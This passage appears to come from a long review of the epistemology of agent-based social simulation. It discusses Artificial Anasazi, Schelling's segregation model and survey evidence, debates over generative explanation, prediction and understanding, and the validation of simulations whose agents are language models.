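Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, tested that rule by letting a computer invent others. Their program started with random rules for choosing a field, built from nine factors such as soil quality, distance and the presence of neighbours. It kept the rules that best matched the population curve, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for 100 generations. They ran the whole search 20 times. In 15 of the searches, the best rule had a lower error than the best earlier calibration of the original model. Some of the winners were very different from one another:

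| How a household chooses its next field | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nearest field (original rule, best earlier calibration) | 733.6 |
| Farthest field | 728.3 |
| Any field in a different zone | 715.5 |
| Highest yield last year | 714.2 |
| Best soil | 706.3 |
| A mixture of six factors | 687.1 |

A model in which households move as far as possible fits the curve about as well as one in which they move as little as possible. This is an example of equifinality, where different mechanisms produce the same observed pattern. The philosopher Carl Craver, whom Zhao and colleagues quote, gives the example of multiplying with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks give the same answers as a person does, but most people do not multiply that way.

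The scores also vary by chance. Four of the 20 searches ended with the rule of moving to a different zone, and the error for that rule ranged from 715.5 to 753.4. That spread is nearly as large as the improvement from the original rule to the best new one. Gunaratne and Garibay therefore ran the original and three of the new strategies 100 times each, with slightly varied parameters, and all three did significantly better than the original. They concluded that the real farmers probably looked for good soil, company or a fresh part of the valley, rather than simply taking the closest plot.

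Their result gives good reason to doubt the original rule, but the positive conclusion needs more support than the fit to the curve. Gunaratne and Garibay find some of that support in archaeological evidence that villages in the region formed larger political communities. Even so, a rule about soil that fits best in a model without trade or warfare might not fit best in a model that includes them. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *The explanatory potential of artificial societies*, argues more generally that such simulations often cannot give full explanations because nobody has validated their models or, in some cases, could.

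Ecologists have a partial remedy called pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues described in *Science* in 2005. A modeller chooses several patterns from different levels of the system and rejects any model that cannot reproduce all of them with the same settings. Each pattern may be easy to match alone, but if the patterns are independent, a wrong rule with a one-in-five chance of matching each one has only a one-in-125 chance of matching three.

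One example is the natural beech forest of central Europe. An early model reproduced the mosaic of young and old patches seen from above but had no vertical layers. Its successor, which had to reproduce the layers as well, also gave realistic results for features its makers had not used in building it, including the age structure of the canopy.

For Long House Valley, suitable patterns might include the total population, the sizes of settlements and their positions in each century. "Farthest field" and "nearest field" should produce quite different maps even if the total is the same. Gunaratne and Garibay acknowledge that they did not test their rules against several patterns in this way, or against the spatial distribution of households. Pattern-oriented modelling is also limited because the patterns may depend on one another, as population and settlement size do, and because several wrong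 models may pass if nobody has thought of the right one.

### What people say about their neighbours

The inputs to Schelling's model are easier to observe than those to a model of a vanished society, because researchers can ask people which neighbourhoods they would accept.

In 1976 Reynolds Farley and colleagues showed white residents of the Detroit area drawings of 15 houses, some occupied by black families. About 7% said they would try to move away if one household were black. The figure was about a quarter for three households, two-fifths for five and nearly two-thirds for eight. Schelling's one-third rule describes few of these people, many of whom said they would try to leave while white families were still a clear majority.

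In 1991 the geographer William Clark tested Schelling's assumptions against surveys from several American cities. The preference curves he found differed in shape from those Schelling had drawn. Black respondents tended to favour a roughly even mixture, while white respondents tended to want a large white majority. Clark nevertheless agreed with Schelling that stable, integrated neighbourhoods were unlikely.

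His result supports Schelling's outcome but weakens the premise that made it surprising. The checkerboard showed that segregation can arise even when everyone would accept a mixed area, but in these surveys many white people would not. It is clear without a simulation that a neighbourhood cannot satisfy both people who want it half black and people who want it four-fifths white.

In 2006 Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare raised a different problem, the sharp threshold in Schelling's model. An agent who wants at least a third of its neighbours to be like itself is equally happy with 34% and 90%, but leaves at 32%. Survey answers suggested to them that people instead find a neighbourhood slightly less attractive with each change in its make-up. Their simulations produced high segregation with thresholds but not with these gradual preferences. They concluded that preferences about race might not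 be enough to explain the segregation of American cities.

Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy replied in 2009 that the amount of chance in the agents' decisions mattered more than the shape of their preferences. In models of this kind, agents usually pick the home they like better but sometimes pick another. Suppose an agent compares two vacant homes, one with 60% like neighbours and one with 40%. Under a standard formula, the odds of choosing the first are e raised to the power of w × 0.2, where w measures how strongly the agent responds to the difference. If w is 1, the agent chooses the first home 55% of the time, so its moves are nearly random. If w is 10, it does so 88% of the time, and clusters can build up. Agents with gradual preferences can therefore segregate too, if they respond reliably enough to small differences.

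The dispute is then about how consistently people act on their preference for one street over another, a number that opinion surveys measure poorly. People can say which street they prefer, but how consistently they act on that preference depends on what is for sale, what they can afford and how much they know. Researchers need records of actual moves to estimate the number.

A smooth curve from a survey also doesn't show whether each person's willingness to leave changes gradually. If some people would leave at one black household in 15, others at three and others at five, the share who would leave rises gradually even though each person has a sharp threshold. In 2012, Yu Xie and Xiang Zhou interpreted white respondents' answers as reflecting different thresholds. When they gave their agents different levels of tolerance, the simulated city ended up less segregated than when all white agents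 were equally tolerant. Schelling's assumption of identical preferences therefore affects the result.

David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein (2008) tested an output instead. Schelling's 1971 article also contains a model of "tipping", in which white residents leave a neighbourhood rapidly once the minority share passes a certain point. Using census data from 1970 to 2000, Card and his colleagues found tipping in most of the American cities they studied, at minority shares between 5% and 20%. The tipping points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes. This is stronger support than a segregated map would be, because differences in income alone can't easily explain a sudden change at a particular share, and because tolerance is an input to the model. The findings support the idea that people react to one another's moves. But tipping points this low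 also suggest that many of those who left were far less tolerant than the agents on the checkerboard.

Other researchers have applied Schelling's model to real cities. Itzhak Benenson and colleagues (2002) simulated Jaffa, a mixed Arab and Jewish part of Tel Aviv, building by building over the four decades to 1995, with agents who cared about the style of a building as well as their neighbours. Carolina Zuccotti and colleagues (2023) based a model on census data from Bradford in England, where the agents considered their neighbours' ethnic group and their social and economic status. Such models include some of what Schelling left out, but according to *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases* (2018), a slightly more complex model may need much more data to calibrate. In a city where ethnic groups differ in income, a preference for neighbours of similar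 status can also separate the groups, so one census map may fit several mixtures of ethnic and status preferences.

### The complaint that nobody tests the models

Most toy simulations have received far less scrutiny than Schelling's. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold examined simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Axelrod had made such simulations famous as a way to study cooperation. Zhao and colleagues report that Arnold found more than thirty years of this work had produced practically no successful empirical applications, and that modellers had largely ignored the failure.

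Arnold also objects to how modellers respond to criticism. They say that a model was only exploratory, without specifying what it was exploring or where its lessons no longer apply, or they say that all models simplify. He accepts the second defence only if researchers can distinguish the cause the model isolates from the other causes at work in the target. If they cannot, no observation could show that the simplification was a mistake.

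Michael Thicke made a similar case in 2020 against models of scientific communities. He argued that philosophers should judge these models by how accurately they represent science and predict its course, and that by this standard most cannot support advice about how to organise research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sociologists of science, by contrast, have tended to combine simulations with empirical studies. Nigel Gilbert, for example, designed his 1997 model to reproduce known regularities in the growth of publications and the distribution of citations.

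Michelini and Šešelja (2026), in *Epistemology of Agent-Based Modeling*, reply to the demand that every model be supported by data. They treat models as a means of making arguments and hold that the right test depends on whether a model is meant to explore, explain or predict. Zollman's model, for instance, needs no such data when it serves only as a counterexample.

This defence does not answer Thicke's criticism, which concerned advice to real scientists, a purpose for which data matter a great deal. It also does not excuse the retreat that Arnold describes. If modellers may choose a model's purpose after seeing how it performs, they can find something for which any model is adequate. The defence works only if modellers state beforehand what the model is for and what result would count against it.

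## When a simulation explains rather than predicts

Many modellers say their simulations are for explaining, not forecasting. *How Computational Models Predict* (2013) notes that critics of forecasting with computer models usually still recommend the models for explaining past events, understanding or learning. But explaining is not obviously easier than forecasting, because an explanation has to identify what produced the result, while a forecast only has to come true.

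### Growing a pattern

Epstein, a member of the team behind Artificial Anasazi, made the best-known case for simulations as explanations in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999). He summed it up in the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern means placing many agents in a suitable environment, letting them follow simple local rules and seeing the pattern arise. Epstein notes that this does not need a computer, so Schelling's model, which used counters, also qualifies.

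Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, wrote the motto as a formula of logic:

∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

Growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, but not sufficient. In the same way, everyone who wins a lottery has a ticket, but few people with tickets win.

Rules that can produce a pattern have what Epstein calls generative sufficiency, which makes them only a "candidate explanation". He points out that if the artificial households reproduced the valley's settlements by stumbling around backwards in blindfolds, nobody would accept that as an explanation. He also mentions a mathematical formula that draws a convincing fern when a computer applies it repeatedly. The tip appears before the outer branches, and a piece of root comes later, which is not how ferns grow.

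A model can sometimes become a candidate explanation very easily. In one of Epstein's examples, two white and two black agents stand in a line, and the model succeeds if the white agents end up at one end and the black agents at the other. Eight of the 24 possible line-ups meet this condition, so a program that shuffled the agents at random would succeed in a third of its runs without explaining anything about segregation.

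The claim that explaining a pattern requires growing it is more controversial. Epstein applies the motto only to questions about how a pattern forms. For example, where everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by switching to the left, which explains why the custom lasts but not how it began. Epstein complains that economists often prove that such a stable arrangement exists without showing that people could reach it in a reasonable time. Some of their proofs only derive a contradiction from the assumption that no such arrangement exists, which doesn't show how to find one.

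Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, think Epstein's motto is overstated, since people presumably explained social phenomena before agent-based models existed. A historian who documents that banks refused mortgages to black families has explained part of how a city became segregated, without running a model. Epstein could answer that the historian has grown the pattern informally, by describing actions that would lead to it. But then the motto only requires us to describe how people's actions led to the result, and a simulation is just one way to do that.

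### Rules that nobody can check

Grüne-Yanoff thinks some simulations do explain events, and gives car crash simulations as an example. Engineers divide the car into small cells, measure the properties of each, and use well-tested laws of mechanics to calculate how the force of the impact travels from cell to cell. They can then explain why the windscreen broke.

The household rules in Artificial Anasazi have no comparable support. The farmers left no written record of how they made decisions, and no established theory covers their choices. Studies of other farming peoples are a weak substitute, because small-scale societies today differ widely in how their members share and cooperate. The model applies the same rules to settlers in an empty valley and to crowded, slowly declining and collapsing populations, so experiments on living people would have to cover all of these very different situations.

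Grüne-Yanoff adds that anyone who had done all these experiments would no longer need the simulation. This seems wrong, because researchers could find out how one household reacts to a bad harvest without knowing what happens when two hundred react at once, which the program calculates.

His objection to candidate explanations is stronger. Listing the ways something could have happened is a big step towards finding out which one did if there are two or three, but if there are thousands, nearly all the work remains. In 1999 Epstein thought that for most of the social sciences, several competing candidates would be "an embarrassment of riches". But in 2005 he suggested that a computer could search for rules automatically, and Gunaratne and Garibay later did this for Long House Valley, finding that "nearest field" and "farthest field" fit the population curve about equally well. *Inverse Generative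 Social Science* (2023) makes such searches a general method, in which the modeller starts with the pattern and lets a computer evolve agents that produce it. As it becomes easier to find rules that reproduce a pattern, the fact that a particular rule does so becomes weaker evidence for that rule.

Grüne-Yanoff suggests that simulations can instead offer possible functional analyses, which break down what a system does into simpler things that its parts do. An early simulation of the atmosphere produced realistic winds for about four weeks and then became chaotic. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that the air loses no energy of motion, though they knew that friction turns some of that energy into heat. This assumption can't describe a cause of real weather, but it shows that the model lacked something to damp disturbances, as one or more processes must do in the real atmosphere.

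In Schelling's checkerboard model, the corresponding function is to turn one departure into several. The counters' preferences about their neighbours do this in the model, and in a city falling house prices might do it too. A functional analysis therefore allows for more causes than Schelling's explanation does, but it doesn't determine which of them operated in a particular city.

### Generation, mechanism and individualism

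Marchionni and Ylikoski distinguish between generating a pattern in a simulation, revealing the mechanism behind it, and explaining it in terms of individuals. Modellers often assume that doing the first also achieves the other two.

Marchionni and Ylikoski quote a counter-motto from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it." Their example of generation without much explanation is Alan Kirman and Nicolaas Vriend's simulation of the Marseille fish market. Buyers in the real market are loyal to particular sellers, and prices vary although the same people meet there every day. The simulated agents repeat whatever has worked well for them, and the program produced both patterns. But Kirman and Vriend changed only one condition, how much the buyers differed from one another. Marchionni and Ylikoski conclude that the model shows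 how the two patterns could arise, but gives little insight into which assumptions produce them.

To find out how a simulation produced a pattern, modellers have to vary its assumptions systematically. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Macy did this with a model of unpopular norms, inspired by "The Emperor's New Clothes". In their model, a few true believers always obey a norm and sometimes pressure others to obey it. Everyone else privately opposes the norm, but may give in to the pressure and then enforce the norm too, to look sincere.

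When agents could see only their neighbours, a small cluster of believers could start a cascade that led the whole population to enforce a norm almost nobody liked. The same believers failed to start one when everyone could see everyone else, as did a much larger number of believers scattered at random. Adding a few random links between distant agents also prevented cascades. Centola and colleagues concluded that unpopular norms thrive where people have a misleading local picture of what others do. These comparisons are much more informative than a single run in which a cascade happened.

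It also counts against methodological individualism, which Marchionni and Ylikoski define as the view that individuals, their properties and their interactions are the only explanation of social phenomena, or the best one. The shape of a network and the clustering of believers are properties of the population, not of any one agent. So are the share of empty squares on the checkerboard and the relative size of its two groups.

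Kincaid and Zahle (2022), in *Are ABM explanations in the social sciences inevitably individualist?*, examine six definitions of an individualist explanation and argue that agent-based models need not fit any of them. The agents can be firms, and their environment can include banks and governments. Di Iorio and Shu-Heng Chen had earlier argued that a less reductive individualism fits these models well, and Di Iorio (2024) replies to Kincaid and Zahle in *Methodological individualism and agent-based computational simulation*. The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to whether a model explains anything, but Marchionni and Ylikoski give a practical reason to care about it. A modeller who assumes that only individuals explain outcomes may design the agents carefully but choose an unrealistic network without checking whether it affects the results.

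### What would happen if something changed

On the philosopher James Woodward's influential interventionist account, a causal explanation has to show how the result would change if someone intervened on the cause. A barometer falls before a storm, but holding its needle in place would not prevent the storm. The needle's movement therefore does not explain the storm, though the drop in air pressure may help explain it.

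Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, add that explanations answer contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Strong prejudice could explain why Chicago is segregated rather than mixed. But it would be an odd explanation of why Chicago is more segregated than its residents would like, which is closer to the question Schelling's model is about.

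The checkerboard model easily passes Woodward's test as long as the question is about counters. A modeller can change the share of like neighbours the agents demand, leave everything else alone and watch the result. The board stays mixed if the agents demand far less than 30% and becomes highly segregated if they demand half.

The same question is much harder to answer for a real city. Going by the model, Chicago would have become mixed if its residents had been more tolerant, but the model leaves out landlords. If landlords would have turned black families away anyway, more tolerance among the neighbours might have changed little. Grüne-Yanoff points out that Woodward's test requires independent evidence that a relationship would survive the imagined change, and a simulation cannot supply that evidence. Šešelja likewise holds that we cannot draw reliable what-if inferences from a model unless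 we know which real possibilities it corresponds to.

Card, Mas and Rothstein found that white residents left at higher minority shares in more tolerant cities. This is the right kind of evidence, but the cities they compared may differ in other ways too, and nobody has changed one city's tolerance and watched what happened.

Marchionni and Ylikoski distinguish two ways of varying a model's assumptions. In robustness analysis, modellers vary the unrealistic assumptions and hope that the result stays the same. They can also vary the assumptions that are supposed to explain the result, and doing so within a realistic range should change it. In the checkerboard model, the result should depend on the agents' demands but not on the shape of the squares. The size of the neighbourhood and the rule for moving do not fit neatly into either group, because they also shift the level of demand at which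 segregation begins. Explaining a city's segregation with the model therefore requires knowing how far people look when they judge a neighbourhood and how they search for a home.

### Matching the parts

A model could give correct answers to what-if questions by luck, or because its maker adjusted it to do so. In a 2011 paper on neuroscience, David Kaplan and Carl Craver therefore proposed a model-to-mechanism requirement. Under this requirement, a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts.

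One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is an equation for finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in parallel and gradually speed up suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. The equation describes this switch well, but Kaplan and Craver argue that it does not explain the switch, because its terms do not stand for parts of the nervous system.

Schelling's model does better than the equation. The rule for when a counter moves represents people's preferences, the moves represent house moves, and each move changes the neighbourhood for the others, as on a real street. Surveys confirm that many people care about the make-up of their neighbourhood, though few of the white residents interviewed in Detroit followed anything like a one-third rule. Nothing on the board represents landlords, banks or rents. Kaplan and Craver allow a model to leave things out, so these gaps do not rule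 it out, but it can explain at most what the preferences contributed.

Batterman and Rice would reject the requirement because their lattice gas does not meet it. They would instead ask for a kind of proof that nobody has for cities.

Even if all the parts are present in a city, they may not have produced the result. Residents might have mild preferences and be willing to move if their neighbours changed, but differences in rent might have separated the groups before anyone had neighbours they disliked. To rule this out, researchers need to observe people acting on their preferences, for example by following who leaves a street after its make-up changes. The sudden departures that Card and his colleagues found suggest that people did react to one another's moves.

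Researchers also need evidence against rival explanations. In 1968 the United States Congress banned discrimination in the sale and rental of most housing, but many American cities remained sharply segregated for decades. This is evidence that legal discrimination was not the only thing keeping the groups apart. But the segregation could have persisted because of mild preferences, strong preferences, hidden discrimination or differences in wealth left by earlier discrimination. The process Schelling described probably contributed to segregation in some cities, but the evidence so far does not show how much.

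Whether a simulation gives a how-actually or a how-possibly explanation depends partly on how generally the explanation is stated. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich makes this point in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (2014), about vegetation that grows in stripes on dry land in places such as Niger. Rain soaks into the soil more easily around plants, which helps others close by, but the plants also take water from those further away. Models in which plants help at short range and compete at long range produce stripes. Scientists can be confident that the real stripes form this way while still disagreeing about the details, such as whether water flowing over the ground matters more than roots drawing it in. The general explanation is then how-actually, while the more detailed versions are still how-possibly.

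For segregation, a detailed version would be that families in Detroit left when fewer than a third of their neighbours were like them. The surveys are evidence against that. A more general version is that people's reactions to one another's moves made some American cities more segregated than they would otherwise have been. This is plausibly true, and it doesn't include the one-third threshold or the grid of squares. An even more general version, that people's choices and circumstances segregated Detroit, is certainly true, but it is so general that it hardly helps anyone work out what would have happened if something had been different.

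### Whether a good explanation has to predict

Someone who watches a barometer can predict a storm without being able to explain it. Similarly, Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses with surprising precision using a model we now know to be wrong (Troitzsch 2009, *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*).

Whether explanation requires prediction is more disputed. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, says that it does not. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes and electrostatics explains lightning, but nobody can predict when and where the next earthquake or lightning bolt will strike. Evolution explains how species arise, but nobody can predict next year's strain of flu. Epstein also considers Artificial Anasazi explanatory, though he would not insist that it is predictive.

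Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that each of these theories is a good explanation exactly to the extent that it predicts. Plate tectonics predicts roughly where earthquakes will happen and explains why they happen there. It can neither predict nor explain an earthquake of a certain strength hitting a certain town on a certain day. They appeal to the philosopher Carl Hempel's "symmetry thesis", which holds that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so anyone who had known the facts in an explanation beforehand could have predicted the event.

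Troitzsch thinks the two sides mean different things by "predict", and distinguishes three questions that a prediction can answer:

- What kinds of behaviour can a system like this show, under various conditions?
- What kind of behaviour will this particular system show in the near future?
- What state will this particular system reach in the near future?

Troitzsch separates three questions that a prediction might answer: what kinds of behaviour to expect under given conditions, what kind of behaviour a particular system will show in the near future, and what state that system will reach. According to him, every good explanation answers the first question and perhaps the second, but not every good explanation answers the third. Epstein has the third in mind when he denies that explanations must predict, while Thompson and Derr are satisfied with answers to the other two. Schelling's model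 answers the first question for boards of counters. A model with good data on a real neighbourhood might answer the second by indicating whether it is likely to tip, without giving the percentages on each street.

We may also fail to answer the third question because we lack data, not because the theory is bad. In a simulated stock market, a modeller can explain a crash by looking up what every agent believed and wanted. But even if the model captured exactly how real markets work, nobody could use it to predict the day of the next crash, because nobody could find out what all the real traders believe and want today. Hempel conceded that sometimes our only evidence that the conditions for an event were met is that the event happened.

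This settles much of the dispute, but Thompson and Derr also say that a good model should lead researchers to expect something important that they did not know before. Epstein has little reason to object, since he praises Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in the same article because physicists deduced the existence of radio waves from it and then found them. The remaining dispute is over how much it counts against an explanation if it leads to no new discoveries. For explanations of what actually happened, Thompson and Derr seem to be right. If the households of Long House Valley really took the nearest free field, this should have consequences that archaeologists can look for, such as where the new fields were in each generation. Without such consequences, it would be hard to see why anyone should prefer that rule to its rivals.

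Thompson and Derr test their own standard with a version of Schelling's model. A town is half black and half white, and families who dislike their neighbourhood go back into a pool, from which officials assign them to homes at random. If people only mind being isolated, the town gradually becomes segregated. But if everyone wants to live almost entirely among their own group, the town stays mixed, because hardly anyone is ever assigned a home they like. A family that wants at least seven of its eight neighbours to be from its own group has only about a one in 28 chance of getting this in a random neighbourhood. Thompson and Derr therefore predict that mixed neighbourhoods are on the whole full of intolerant people trying to leave, and that segregated ones are full of tolerant people who are slightly embarrassed to live there.

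This bold prediction, which they admit they have not checked, is probably wrong for most real cities. People there choose their homes rather than receiving them at random, so intolerant families can move straight to areas where their own group is the majority. The higher tipping points in more tolerant cities also suggest that mixed neighbourhoods last longer where people are tolerant. The prediction is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the rule for moving.

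### Understanding and the feeling of it

Defenders of toy models often say that these models provide understanding. Reutlinger and colleagues hold that someone understands a phenomenon through a model if the model explains the phenomenon and the person grasps the model. Simplicity makes toy models easier to grasp, but it does not make their explanations true. If the model gives only a how-possibly explanation, the person gains only how-possibly understanding.

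Priori (2025), in *Simulare per spiegare*, argues that agent-based models in economics genuinely explain because they give how-possibly explanations. Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation*, argues instead that how-possibly models can provide understanding although they do not, strictly speaking, explain. The disagreement is largely about whether a possible explanation should be called an explanation. Either way, further evidence is needed to show that the simulated process actually took place.

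Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, explain more specifically what people gain from Schelling's model. They distinguish a causal scenario, a story about how a particular outcome came about, from a causal mechanism scheme, a general outline of a process that could feature in many such stories. Schelling added a scheme to the possible explanations for segregation. They think this can improve our understanding of a city even if the process did not operate there.

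Suppose the police suspect a man because he had a key to the house, and then learn that his sister had one too. Even if she is innocent, they understand the case better, because they now know that the key alone does not show who did it. Similarly, after Schelling's model, a segregated map alone is no longer good evidence that the residents are bigots. But Grüne-Yanoff's warning about long lists still applies. Learning of another suspect helps the police if they can investigate her, but it helps much less if ten thousand people had keys.

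People can easily think they understand something when they do not. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to draw correct what-if inferences, which other people can test, and distinguish it from the sense of understanding, which is only a feeling. They cite the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down, step by step, how the devices work. Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that being able to predict how a thing will behave is just one sign of understanding it, and that science also requires people to state the principles involved.

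Models can make this illusion worse, because people who understand a model well may assume they understand its target equally well. People can also misunderstand the model itself. In Thompson and Derr's town, for example, the most intolerant families stay mixed, although someone who has watched the counters form clusters might expect more intolerance always to mean more segregation.

Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott make this point against economic models in *It's Just a Feeling* (2013). They were responding to Julian Reiss's paradox: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts can explain. Alexandrova and Northcott solve it by denying that the models explain. They argue that the sense of insight a model gives is no evidence that the model describes a real cause.

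In later work they apply the same standard to the truces between enemy trenches in the First World War, which Axelrod had interpreted as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the historian Tony Ashworth's detailed evidence explains the truces and that the game adds little. Their standard is strict, but it seems right for claims about what actually caused something. It is compatible with Ylikoski and Aydinonat's more modest claim, since people can check whether a new possibility has changed what they should infer from the evidence.

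### Runs that nobody can follow

If understanding requires people to grasp a model, it is hard to see how they could gain understanding from a simulation with billions of steps. Reutlinger and colleagues note that Hartmann had earlier described complex simulations as black boxes for the individual scientist. Epstein and Beisbart both regard a simulation run as a deduction, but a deduction that no human can read does not by itself help anyone understand.

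Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think of a model as an extension of the user's own reasoning, and of scientific understanding as something that a community has collectively. On this view, researchers can use a program to understand a system even if none of them can follow all the program's steps, provided that the program lets them answer what-if questions correctly.

A planner with a sealed box that correctly answered every what-if question about segregation in Chicago could choose good policies and, by the what-if standard, would understand a great deal. But if asked why a policy worked, the planner could only ask the box more questions. By Ylikoski's further standard, the planner would not have scientific understanding until someone used the answers to work out the principles and could state them.

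Modellers can sometimes explain the results of long and complicated runs. Nobody could follow every step of Galan and Izquierdo's runs of Axelrod's metanorms model, but their explanation of why the norm collapses takes only a few sentences. It also answers a what-if question by showing why a bigger reward for cheating, surprisingly, makes the norm last.

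## Simulations whose agents are language models

In the agent-based models described so far, a modeller or a search program wrote the rules that the agents follow. Since 2023, many researchers have instead generated agents' actions with large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The modeller describes a person in ordinary language. At each step, the simulation program sends the language model this description, a record of what the agent has seen and done, its present situation, and a request for the agent's next action. The simulation program treats the reply as an action and updates the simulated world.

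In an early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put language-model agents in a small simulated town. After two simulated days they interviewed the agents, and 100 people compared the answers from four versions of the agents with answers written by a human.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, applied the method to residential segregation, as Schelling had studied it. They simulated 32 homes on an American street in the mid-twentieth century and gave each household a written profile that included its racial group. Every six months for ten simulated years, each household received news of its neighbours and chose one of eleven actions, such as talking to a neighbour or moving away. In some runs, they added to the profile that the family would rather not live where most of the neighbours "are not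 your own kind". Unlike Schelling, they set no threshold for moving, so the language model determined how this preference affected each family's choices.

### What the modeller no longer knows

Anyone can check whether a program follows Schelling's rule, but a language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can work out a rule from them. This epistemic opacity is greater than that of a simulation with many simple steps, because nobody can fully explain even a single move. A modeller can verify the code that passes information between agents, but has no exact rule to check the agents against. Zhao and colleagues add that companies sometimes change their models or the hidden instructions given to them without notice, so the same simulation may give different results later. Modellers can avoid this by running an openly available model on their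 own computers.

The agents also differ from real people in ways that nobody chose. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) cites evidence that language models write more politely and at greater length than people, and that they often exaggerate stereotypes when playing a member of a social group. Von Thünen knew that he had left out rivers, but a modeller whose agents settle an argument may not know whether they did so only because they are unusually polite.

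The simulated street seems to contain an assumption of this kind that nobody chose. Without an added sentence about preferences, 5.8% of white households left in each half-year, compared with 3.4% of Black households. Nothing in the instructions called for this difference, so it probably comes from the training text about race and housing in that period. Adding the sentence about being outnumbered raised the rates to 11.2% for white households and 5.2% for Black households. Taken literally, that sentence gave Black households more reason to leave at first, since they began as only 30% of the street. The mix changed as new families arrived, which may explain part of the result, but the models may also have drawn on accounts of white families leaving mixed areas.

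Small changes of wording can alter the outcome too. In another of Liu and colleagues' simulations, four players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The team tried 26 ways of saying that a player dislikes ending up with less than the others, which should make players contribute more often, but half of them made players contribute less often. Telling players to put in about what they expected from the others raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12 percentage points when the sentence came at the end of the profile, but by only about four when it came near the beginning. A modeller can also write instructions that force the result, for example by telling agents to become more extreme after every argument and then reporting that they polarised.

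### Patterns already in the training text

Language models learn from text that includes social science, so a simulation may appear to discover a pattern that its agents' training text already described. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to a study by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli. In that study, randomly paired agents each chose a name, such as F or J. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents saw only the history of their own games, but the whole population came to use one name.

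Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 language models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how play would end. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many predicted it. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that nobody can tell from the simulation whether the agents formed a convention or reproduced what has been written about such games. They also objected that, after a match, the program deletes an agent's other names, which makes later matches more likely whatever the language model does.

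Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. If the agents had rigidly followed the advice to repeat their first successful choice, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed. In other runs, a small group committed to a different name overturned an established convention. In populations of Llama 3.1 agents, the convention sometimes changed even without such a group. These results do not fit a memorised account in which players agree and then stick to their choice.

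The reply is a convincing defence of claims about populations of language models, the study's main subject, but it gives less support to claims about people. The models' tendency to repeat a successful choice may still come from the literature, and researchers already knew that much simpler agents can reach agreement in this game. Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede that training text may spoil tests such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer. In their informal trials, most models' outputs attributed their choices to existing research.

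Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that cannot be in the training text, though researchers would then have to find out how people play it. People have this problem to some extent too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games.

### Agreement with real people

Language-model agents are attractive mainly because they can respond to situations the modeller did not foresee. The scientists in Zollman's model could share results but not argue about them, whereas language-model agents can argue, spread rumours and bring up old grievances. Their behaviour may still vary less than people's does, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the concerns researchers have raised.

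Some of the best evidence for these agents comes from simulations of real individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to talk to over 1,000 American adults for two hours each. The team gave language models information from these interviews, then compared the simulated people's responses to surveys and behavioural experiments with those of the real participants. The participants repeated the surveys and experiments two weeks later so that the team could measure how consistent their own responses were. A later version of the study includes results from two generations of models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5.

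*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that, for 1,052 participants, the agents scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes. The score compares how often agents matched participants' answers with how often participants repeated their own answers after two weeks. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, an agent that matched 68% would score 85%, because 68 is 85% of 80. Agents that had only demographic information, such as age and sex, scored about 70%, so the interviews added about 15 points.

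Further training on human answers can also help. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites a model called SOCRATES, which researchers trained on individual responses from experiments. It matched the spread of answers in new studies 26% better than the model they started with. In the paper's own simulation, about 6% of the simulated answers to opinion surveys would have had to change for the totals to match the real ones. For new questions, the figure was about 5%, though the comparison figures were under 4%.

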